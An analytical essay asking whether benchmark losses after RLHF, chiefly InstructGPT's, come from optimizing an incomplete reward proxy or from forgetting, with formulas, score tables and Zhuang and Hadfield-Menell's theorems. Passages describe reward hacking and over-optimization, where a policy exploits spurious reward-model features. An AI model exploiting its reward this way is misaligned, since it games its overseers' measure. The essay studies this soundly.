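# Whether RLHF benchmark regressions support Goodhart-style worries about optimizing proxies

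## How preference training works, and the two explanations in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people, or a model of people's judgments, score highly. Developers use it, alongside newer methods, to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People usually prefer the resulting model, but it sometimes does worse than it did before RLHF on tests of reading comprehension, translation or general knowledge, even though the training did not aim to lower those scores.

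The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its earlier model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that their hired labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and also that RLHF had lowered scores on several public benchmarks. (The 85 percent comes from a version with a partial repair for those losses, though the repair barely changed what labelers preferred.)

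Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) found that the pattern persists in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human comparisons about harmlessness. The share of comparisons in which the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one rose from 45.25 to 53.92 percent, while its average on five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics fell from 76.86 to 71.44. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.49 points from the same training, so the size of the loss varies between models.

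Researchers call a fall like this a regression. A broader worry is that strongly optimizing an imperfect target does damage. Whether regressions support that worry depends on why they happen, and understanding the causes requires some detail about the training.

### From raw text to a preferred answer

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, adjusts a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of text. Most of what benchmarks measure comes from this stage, but the resulting network only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated web text about internet gambling law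 and plant breeders' rights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It uses the same training method, but the text is now prompts followed by good responses. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote the responses to about 13,000 prompts.

Then comes the reward model, a separate network that gives each response a single number. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, across about 33,000 prompts. They trained the reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a labeler would pick:

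$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w and y_l are the two responses, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73 percent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

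The reward model is a proxy, a rough but measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, it correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by the labelers who supplied its training data and 69.6 percent of those made by other labelers. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response. The reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 customer prompts for this stage. Current pipelines have more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Kim and colleagues used, optimizes the same objective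 directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

### What the training maximizes

The basic objective has two parts, a reward and a penalty for moving away from a starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy π is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. D is the set of training prompts, x is a prompt from that set, and y is a response the policy generates. 𝔼 means an average. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref.

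D_KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. It penalizes new behavior much more than it penalizes dropping old behavior. If the policy always gives one response that the reference model would have given one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8. If the policy instead stops giving half of the reference model's responses, by probability, and keeps the other half in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.69.

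Ouyang and colleagues included the KL penalty to limit over-optimization, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. The mathematics shows how β does this. As Lambert derives, the best possible policy under the objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

For every β by which one response's score exceeds another's, its odds against the other multiply by about 2.7. A small β therefore lets modest score differences change behavior greatly.

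Both parts of the objective are averages over the training prompts only. For InstructGPT, those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96 percent of the data was in English. In a labeled sample, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of requests, while classification and question answering made up about 18 percent. A French translation benchmark has almost no overlap with these prompts. Reading comprehension has some, but even there the reward is based on a labeler's predicted approval, not on whether the response matches the benchmark's answer key.

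So if the policy gets worse at translating French, the reward hardly changes, and neither does the penalty, which measures drift only on responses to training prompts. Training can still change the policy's translations, because the same weights are used to write a customer's short story and to translate French.

### Two uses of Goodhart's law

The worry about imperfect targets is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people have since interpreted the law so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous. This ambiguity causes trouble in the debate over RLHF because the same name covers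 two different failures.

In one explanation, the proxy stops tracking its target. This matches Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. This can happen in several ways. Selecting hard on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019). Optimization can also reach extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Or the proxy may rely on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers answer length as a possible example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to use length as a cue, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

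*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example of how such a flaw can escape notice. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that favors the third answer. It ranks the two common answers correctly, so anyone checking it against ordinary output would find it informative. But the third answer, the rarest and worst, gets the highest reward. If its reward exceeds each of the others by at least four times β, the formula above raises its probability from 2 percent to more than half.

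*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in real training, where high reward corresponds to real quality until strong optimization pushes the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the proxy has very large errors.

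The other failure is omission, in which the proxy may still track everything it covers, but optimizing it harms what it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with the story of King Midas, who got exactly the gold he asked for and starved. The paper analyzes a world of limited resources in which the reward includes only some of the things people value, so optimization takes resources from the rest. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) places this result under Goodhart's law too, and cites it as a link between the law and catastrophic outcomes.

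The InstructGPT regressions look much more like omission than like lost tracking. Labelers still strongly preferred the trained model's answers on customer prompts, which would be unlikely if the reward had diverged badly from their judgment there, and the losses appeared on other tasks. Lost tracking makes answers worse on the prompts the reward model scores, whereas omission can leave those answers excellent. This difference remains even if the target is defined as everything the developers care about, which would make omission one way of failing to track it.

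### Alignment tax and catastrophic forgetting

Papers often use two other common terms as if they were interchangeable. The first, the alignment tax, is the loss of other abilities that comes with training a model on human preferences. The term applies whatever the cause of the loss.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) traces research on it to McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work on early neural networks. A network's skills share weights, so an update that improves the new task also affects the others. If the old task no longer appears in training, nothing corrects those changes.

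"Catastrophic" is usually too strong a word for forgetting in language models. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training in almost 30 cases and found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used pipelines. They counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly after, because an average can hide losses behind gains on other questions. They also corrected for guessing, since two models that answer a two-option test at random would appear to show 25 percent forgetting despite having no knowledge to lose. They acknowledge that even the corrected count may include questions where the model still has the knowledge but the prompt no longer brings it out.

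Kim and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as the average benchmark score before training minus the score after. Under that definition, every overall regression counts as forgetting, whatever caused it. This is a good way to measure the loss, but a large value is not evidence about the cause.

### The two explanations

The proxy explanation is that optimization weakens abilities the reward does not measure when weakening them raises the reward.

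The forgetting explanation is that abilities decline because weight updates made for one purpose disturb weights that served another. The decline is a side effect of retraining and does not increase the reward. It can also happen in supervised fine-tuning, where there is no reward to maximize.

In both explanations, the reward omits the damaged abilities, so that omission doesn't favor either one. They differ on whether losing an ability raises the reward score. Both could be true, with each accounting for the loss of different abilities or for different parts of the same loss.

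If the proxy explanation is right, a drop of a few points on a reading test matters because it is a small, measurable instance of a general danger. *Embedded Agency* says that optimization "amplifies slight differences" between what people say they want and what they really want, and Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the problem becomes more important as optimization becomes more powerful. A stronger optimizer whose reward left out something more important than translation could then do far worse damage, possibly to something no benchmark measures.

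If the forgetting explanation is right, the regressions are an engineering problem that developers can try to reduce with better training recipes, and anyone worried about strong optimization of proxies needs other evidence. The regressions would still matter for safety because, as Ouyang and colleagues argue, people have an incentive to use the unaligned model if alignment makes it less capable.

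## The InstructGPT regressions and how mixing in pretraining text repaired them

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are long obsolete, but much of the argument about why RLHF lowers benchmark scores still starts from them. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which studies this drop (the "alignment tax") as forgetting, takes its method of measuring the tax and several of its tests from the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), which studies reward design, cites the same paper and finds that the tax grows when the reward is missing one of its components.

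Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of their model, each at three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights). GPT-3 had only pretraining. The SFT model added supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations. The PPO model then added reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization, and PPO-ptx mixed pretraining text into that reinforcement learning. The large regressions occurred in the PPO model, while the name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx, which already includes the repair.

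### How the tests score an answer

The two tests the team used to develop the repair both measure reading comprehension. In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a paragraph, and the prompt includes an instruction to reply "Not in background" if the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. DROP requires some counting, sorting or comparison. One passage lists the share of a city's population in each age band, and the question is which band had the second most people. The reference answer is "25 to 44."

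Both tests use a score called F1, which compares the words of the response with those of the reference answer. If P is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. The response "25 to 44" scores 100. "It was the group aged 25 to 44" is just as correct, but only three of its eight words match, so it scores about 55 if every word counts. A model can therefore lose F1 points by becoming chattier, without reading any worse. The French-to-English translation test has a similar weakness, because its metric, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation.

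Ouyang and colleagues ran most tests with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and usually an instruction. A few-shot prompt also contains solved examples, from which the model can pick up the expected form of an answer. The few-shot prompts included four extra passages with questions and answers for the reading tests, and fifteen sentence pairs for the translation test.

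### What fell and what rose

These are the scores of the 175-billion-weight models. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
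| QuAC, few-shot (F1) | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SST, few-shot (% correct) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| RTE, few-shot (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA (% true and informative) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Training with plain PPO cut GPT-3's few-shot score by a quarter on SQuADv2, a fifth on DROP and a third on translation. The score also fell about nine points on QuAC, where the model answers a series of questions about one paragraph. SQuADv2 has 11,873 questions, so sampling error can't explain its fall of almost 18 points. The losses varied widely across benchmarks. The score fell only about three points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and didn't fall at all on SST,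 where it judges whether a snippet of text is positive or negative.

Some scores rose. The PPO model beat GPT-3 by almost ten points on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a conclusion, an ability the reward did not target. But this gain is weak evidence, because it amounts to only 27 of the test's 277 questions, and the 6-billion-parameter model lost 27 on the same test.

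The rise on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is much larger, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic judges used for scoring overstated the PPO models' gains. When people rated the answers, the improvements were small but significant. Truthfulness also figured in the reward, since labelers considered it when they ranked responses for training, although their instructions put helpfulness first.

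HellaSwag is a firmer example of an unrewarded ability improving. It has about 10,000 questions, and PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on it at all three model sizes. The extra pretraining text may have caused this improvement.

The largest model's scores fell most. Plain PPO lowered the few-shot SQuADv2 scores of the 1.3-billion, 6-billion and 175-billion models by 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points, and their translation scores by 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 points. After PPO, the 175-billion model scored slightly below the 6-billion model on SQuADv2 and more than three points below it on translation, so on these tests the training had wiped out the benefit of having 29 times as many weights. The larger drop can't safely be attributed to size itself, because each size had its own learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the weights) and the team could try only two at the largest size.

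### The part of the loss that needs no reward

The SFT model scored almost four points below GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and almost five below it on translation. On zero-shot DROP, plain PPO scored 14.5 points below GPT-3, and the SFT model had already lost 11.7 of those points. The reward played almost no part in the SFT model's training, since Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model only to choose which trained version to keep.

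At least some of the DROP loss is probably a change in how the SFT model answers rather than in what it can work out. When the prompt included solved examples, GPT-3 gained about eight points and the SFT model gained twenty, which put it slightly above GPT-3. Four sample passages seem unlikely to restore a lost ability to reason about numbers, but they could easily show a model trained on labelers' full responses that it should answer with only a phrase. The plain PPO model's losses are harder to explain this way because they remain large even with examples.

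PPO started from a model that is not in the table. That model was trained for only two passes over the demonstrations, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT model in the table was trained for 16 passes. Subtracting one column from the next therefore can't show that supervised fine-tuning caused four points of the SQuADv2 loss and reinforcement learning the other fourteen.

That starting model probably did much better than the SFT column suggests. In a longer PPO-ptx run at 1.3 billion weights, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's, while the SFT model of the same size was 12 points below GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2. If the same was true at 175 billion weights, reinforcement learning caused nearly all of the SQuADv2 loss, not just fourteen points of it. These scores don't show whether the loss came from the reward or merely from continued updating of the weights.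 *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* avoids the uncertainty about the starting point by comparing each model after RLHF with the exact model it started from.

### The added term

The repair adds one term to the training objective. In the notation used earlier, PPO-ptx maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

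The first average is the familiar reward with its KL penalty, and the reference model π_ref is the two-pass model just described. In the new term, z is a passage drawn at random from the data that trained GPT-3, and log π(z) is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that passage. It is a sum over the passage's words or word fragments:

$$\log \pi(z)=\sum_t \log \pi(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

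Here z_t is the next fragment and z_{<t} is everything before it. If the policy gives the correct next fragment a probability of one half, that fragment contributes −0.69 to the sum. If reinforcement learning on customer prompts lowers the probability to one quarter, the contribution drops to −1.39, and maximizing the sum pushes the weights back toward the better prediction. The sum is the pretraining objective, used alongside the new one. Researchers call the general technique replay.

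The coefficient γ sets the strength of the new term. Plain PPO has γ = 0, and the main PPO-ptx models used γ = 27.8 with β = 0.02. Because the new term and the reward are in different units, a γ of 27.8 doesn't mean that pretraining text matters 28 times as much as reward.

The team ran 256,000 episodes, each a single response to one prompt, so each customer prompt came up roughly eight times. For every episode, the team also drew eight pretraining examples, about two million in all. At each step, the training code computed one update from the rewards and another from the pretraining text, multiplied the pretraining update by γ, and added the two.

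Using eight pretraining examples per episode was a compromise between training time and performance. With four, the policy often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during training. With 32, preliminary experiments gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long. Using eight doubled the training time compared with using no pretraining text, but the largest PPO-ptx model still needed less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

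The replay term covers text from the whole pretraining collection, while the KL penalty covers only responses to customer prompts. The replay term therefore falls if an update makes French sentences harder to predict.

### How much mixing, and why not a stronger penalty

Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for γ on the 1.3-billion-weight model. Values of 20 or above eliminated the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, although the tests differed in their sensitivity to γ. A value of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. Raising γ lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but the reduction was small at 27.8, and labelers' ratings changed little with the exact value. On prompts written for the original GPT-3, labelers rated PPO-ptx slightly below plain PPO at the larger sizes.

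In the 175-billion-parameter model, mixing recovered all of the few-shot loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. The SQuADv2 result slightly overstates the method's benefit, since the team had tuned γ on SQuADv2 and DROP. Translation and QuAC are better evidence because the team did not tune γ on them. On QuAC, the score rose from 36.00 to 46.99, slightly above GPT-3's. The team chose the final checkpoints by human ratings after trying several learning rates, so the PPO and PPO-ptx models in the table may differ in more than the mixing.

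A simpler repair would be to raise β, which keeps the policy closer to where it began. The team tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, without the replay term and with GPT-3 as the reference model. They raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The reward fell sharply, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover. Results were similar when the reference was the model from which PPO had started.

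Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself is critical to the repair, which is consistent with the KL penalty applying only on customer prompts. The experiment covered one small model and two tests, so it doesn't show that a KL penalty can never preserve an ability. But it makes it hard to argue that the default penalty was just too weak.

The KL penalty was still needed when pretraining text was mixed in. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with the penalty coefficient β at 0 and at 2, and the best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02. Mixing also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, whereas PPO runs without it broke down at rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

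### What mixing left behind

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. With examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model was 3.2 BLEU points behind on translation and 1.9 F1 points behind on DROP. On SQuADv2, it had fully recovered with examples but was 4.5 points behind without them. OpenAI gave a rosier account in its public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), writing that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities," as measured by academic tests.

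The repair looks much weaker in the zero-shot results for reading comprehension. On zero-shot DROP, the 175-billion-parameter model recovered only about two of the 14 points that plain PPO had lost, and the 6-billion model's score fell from 12.3 to 10.6. The contrast with few-shot results is clearest for the 6-billion model on SQuADv2. With examples in the prompt, mixing raised its score from 52.3 to 63.8, above GPT-3's 62.3. Without examples, its score went from 47.4 to 47.2, below GPT-3's 58.7.

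The most likely reason is the one the SFT results suggest. A prompt full of solved examples looks like a document with a pattern to continue, and training on raw text helps the model continue it. When the prompt is only a question, the model still answers like an assistant, and the extra words may lower its F1 score. If so, part of the remaining gap comes from a change of style that the developers wanted, and we don't need forgetting or a bad proxy to explain that part. Researchers could test this with a grader that accepts correct answers in full sentences.

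Mixing in pretraining text also restored some behavior that nobody was trying to preserve, and on two bias tests the return toward GPT-3 was an improvement. Winogender tests whether a model links occupations with one gender by measuring how evenly it divides its probability between sentences with male and female pronouns. A score of 1 means an even split. GPT-3 scored 0.735, plain PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, a broader test of social bias that uses the same measure, the three models scored 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413, respectively.

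Mixing in pretraining text made the model less truthful than plain PPO did. In one version of TruthfulQA, the prompt combines sample answers with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The automatic judges rated 58.8 percent of plain PPO's answers both true and informative, against 31.5 percent for PPO-ptx and 24.2 percent for GPT-3. In the human evaluation, the smallest PPO-ptx model was slightly worse than GPT-3. Mixing in pretraining text preserves whatever that text teaches, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that it may make undesirable behavior more likely if the text contains it. They suggest filtering the text for toxic content.

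Later developers have been more selective about the text they replay. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model with a trillion weights, describes adding the same kind of term to reinforcement learning and cites InstructGPT for it. The text consists of high-quality samples selected by hand rather than random passages from pretraining. The stated aims are to prevent forgetting and to keep the model from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks.

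The InstructGPT repair also weakened as training went on. Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx run to 512,000 episodes and repeated it with three random seeds. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's but ended slightly below. The default recipe supplies fresh pretraining text with every episode, but at that strength, mixing in this text only slowed the losses on these two tests. The team also found no benefit from training a model of this size beyond 256,000 episodes.

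## The case that incomplete proxies cause the losses

InstructGPT's reward had no term for French translation, and translation got worse as plain PPO raised the reward. According to the proxy explanation, the omission caused the loss, because optimization tends to degrade whatever the objective leaves out.

The best-known statement of this idea comes from *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) on the website Edge. Russell wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell was writing about highly capable future systems, not test scores. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* shows that the remark followed an argument that machines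 could become very good at making decisions while their objectives still failed to match human values.

The word "often" matters because optimization puts pressure on an omitted variable only if changing that variable helps the objective. A forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, calls Russell's claim "not immediately obvious." The claim is probably true when maximizing the measured variables takes them to unusual values, but may not be when they only need to reach ordinary ones. The proxy explanation therefore needs a reason why high reward and good translation would conflict. The reason Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give is that both draw on the same limited resource.

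### A world with one budget

In their model, a list of L numbers describes the state of the world. Each number is the level of an attribute that people value, and utility U rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound b_i. A single constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up part of a common budget.

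A designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually and can take any path that stays within the budget, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value.

Theorem 1 is about where this process ends. If the world settles at some state s\*, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof is short. Suppose that an omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound at s\*. Lower it by a small amount ε. This frees some of the budget, which can pay for a small increase δ in an attribute j that the proxy counts:

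$$s' = s^{*} - \varepsilon\,e_k + \delta\,e_j$$

Here e_k is a list with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, and e_j is the same for position j. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value, because the proxy does not depend on k. So s\* was not the best state for the proxy, and the process could not have ended there. A thorough optimizer would make this change even if a large loss of k yielded only a tiny gain in j.

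Theorem 1 doesn't imply a bad outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state "may not even be suboptimal." *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two attributes, x and y, which can't be negative or add up to more than 5. Utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Maximizing the proxy sets y to 5 and x to 0. Although the proxy omits x, which people value, this gives the highest possible utility, 10, because they value y twice as much.

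If the best possible state keeps some of an omitted attribute, fully optimizing the proxy will miss that state. This alone does not show that the result is worse than the starting point.

Under Theorem 2, the outcome is bad if, for every utility level u, the set of states that fit the budget and have utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, any change to the world becomes impossible or undesirable if taken far enough. Neth's example fails this condition if x has no lower bound, since one can give up x for more y forever without utility falling.

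Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, when the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that without the condition, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

Diminishing returns are the most natural way to meet the condition. It holds if attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, each extra unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed amount, and the utility gained per unit of budget shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

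Neth raises two objections to this theorem. The first is that lower bounds on the attributes may prevent the loss. In another of his examples, utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither attribute can be negative, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy always ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 for someone who started at (3, 3), but a gain of 0.25 for someone who started at (2, 2). The second objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, though surely optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there's a limit to how bad things can get.

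Both objections matter for benchmarks. An F1 or BLEU score can't go below zero, so the unlimited harm in Theorem 2 has no counterpart in the InstructGPT results. And a company whose customers write almost entirely in English might be better off with a model that gives better answers but is somewhat worse at French. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, also notes that optimizing a proxy more strongly doesn't always reduce the quality the proxy stands for.

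### A worked example

The sequence of values in this example is invented, but the set-up comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who used it to describe a website that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. None can be negative, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and utility is the sum of all four. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

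Suppose the site starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and the optimizer then steadily shifts the budget toward the proxy.

| State | Proxy | Sum of omitted attributes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, because the site was short of revenue and engagement, and then falls below where it began. The omitted attributes fall throughout, even while the site is improving overall. A benchmark regression corresponds to a fall in the omitted attributes (third column), not in utility (fourth column), so even if the proxy explanation is correct, a regression doesn't show that training has gone too far. InstructGPT could have lost some reading comprehension and still have been in the phase where utility rises,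 and its labelers' strong preference for it suggests that it was.

The price of reward also goes up. If p is the proxy and q is the sum of the omitted attributes, then along this path

$$q = \sqrt{200 - p^2}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dp} = -\frac{p}{q}$$

At the start, the omitted attributes fall about a seventh as fast as the proxy rises. In the second row they fall as fast as the proxy rises, and in the third row about seven times as fast. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains only 0.14 while the omitted attributes lose their last 2 units. An optimizer that stopped just short of the maximum would avoid most of the damage, which is one argument for penalties and early stopping.

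This depends on the site having used up its budget at the start. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where the squares sum to only 52, the proxy could rise from 2 to 10 without reducing diversity or well-being.

### From websites to language models

When the model is applied to RLHF, the counted attributes are the qualities that the reward model scores in answers to customers, such as following instructions. The omitted attributes are abilities that those answers don't exercise, such as translating French. The amount of optimization is the reward gained, not the number of training steps, because the abilities are supposed to have been lost in exchange for reward.

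This account predicts that the omitted abilities fall as the reward rises, with each further gain in reward reducing them by more than the last. Two findings fit this prediction. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* reports that the alignment tax grows when the reward is missing a component, and Ouyang and colleagues found that giving pretraining text more weight lowered the reward, although the reduction was small at the setting they chose.

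Other InstructGPT results fit less well. Under Theorem 1, every omitted ability would end at its minimum, yet plain PPO left the largest model's few-shot score for judging whether text is positive or negative unchanged. A defender of the proxy explanation can reply that training stopped long before the limit the theorem describes. That's a fair reply because, as Neth points out, the theorem doesn't specify how fast anything falls. But then almost any pattern of partial losses is compatible with the theorem, so the observed pattern does little to confirm it.

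A deeper problem is the assumption that lowering any attribute frees budget for the others. This is plausible for money or space on a web page, but abilities often support each other. A model that misreads a customer's paragraph will write a worse summary of it, and a labeler may notice. If so, losing reading comprehension would lower the reward, so optimization would tend to preserve it. Translation is a better candidate for sacrifice because so few customers asked for it. The large fall on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, therefore counts somewhat against the proxy explanation, unless much of it came from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

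Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also allows a worst case in which the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a minuscule gain in the proxy. To exclude this, they have to add an assumption they call efficiency, under which the robot may reduce content diversity, for example, but only to increase revenue or engagement. The proxy explanation of RLHF regressions needs a similar assumption. If training destroys translation ability and that loss does not help increase the reward, it is a case of forgetting, even though the reward was incomplete.

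### What the shared resource could be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a common budget rather than deriving it from how neural networks work. If reward and translation had separate budgets, maximizing one would not take resources from the other, and the swap in the proof of Theorem 1 would be impossible. So the proxy explanation needs a resource that the abilities share and that is scarce enough to force a trade-off between them. Network capacity, the distance the model may move from its starting point, and response length are candidates.

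The losses could instead come from limited capacity. If all of a network's weights were fully in use, learning what labelers like would mean overwriting something else. Larger models should then lose less from the same training, since they have more room. In the InstructGPT experiments, the largest model lost the most on SQuADv2 and translation, though its different learning rate makes the comparison unreliable. The effect of mixing in pretraining text is stronger evidence against the capacity explanation. It brought the largest model's few-shot SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level with the same number of weights, while labelers' preferences barely changed. That network evidently had room for both, at least on that test. Capacity could still be the limit in a much smaller network, or in one that has to learn much more during RLHF.

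The second candidate is the distance from the starting model, which the KL penalty limits. This works like a budget, but it doesn't force trade-offs between abilities. The penalty counts drift only on training prompts, so preserving an ability those prompts don't cover, such as translating French, uses none of the budget. Even among the training prompts, the ideal policy makes no trade-offs, because its formula applies to each prompt separately. The best response to a request for a story doesn't depend on how the model responds to a request for a translation, so any conflict between the two has to come from the weights they share.

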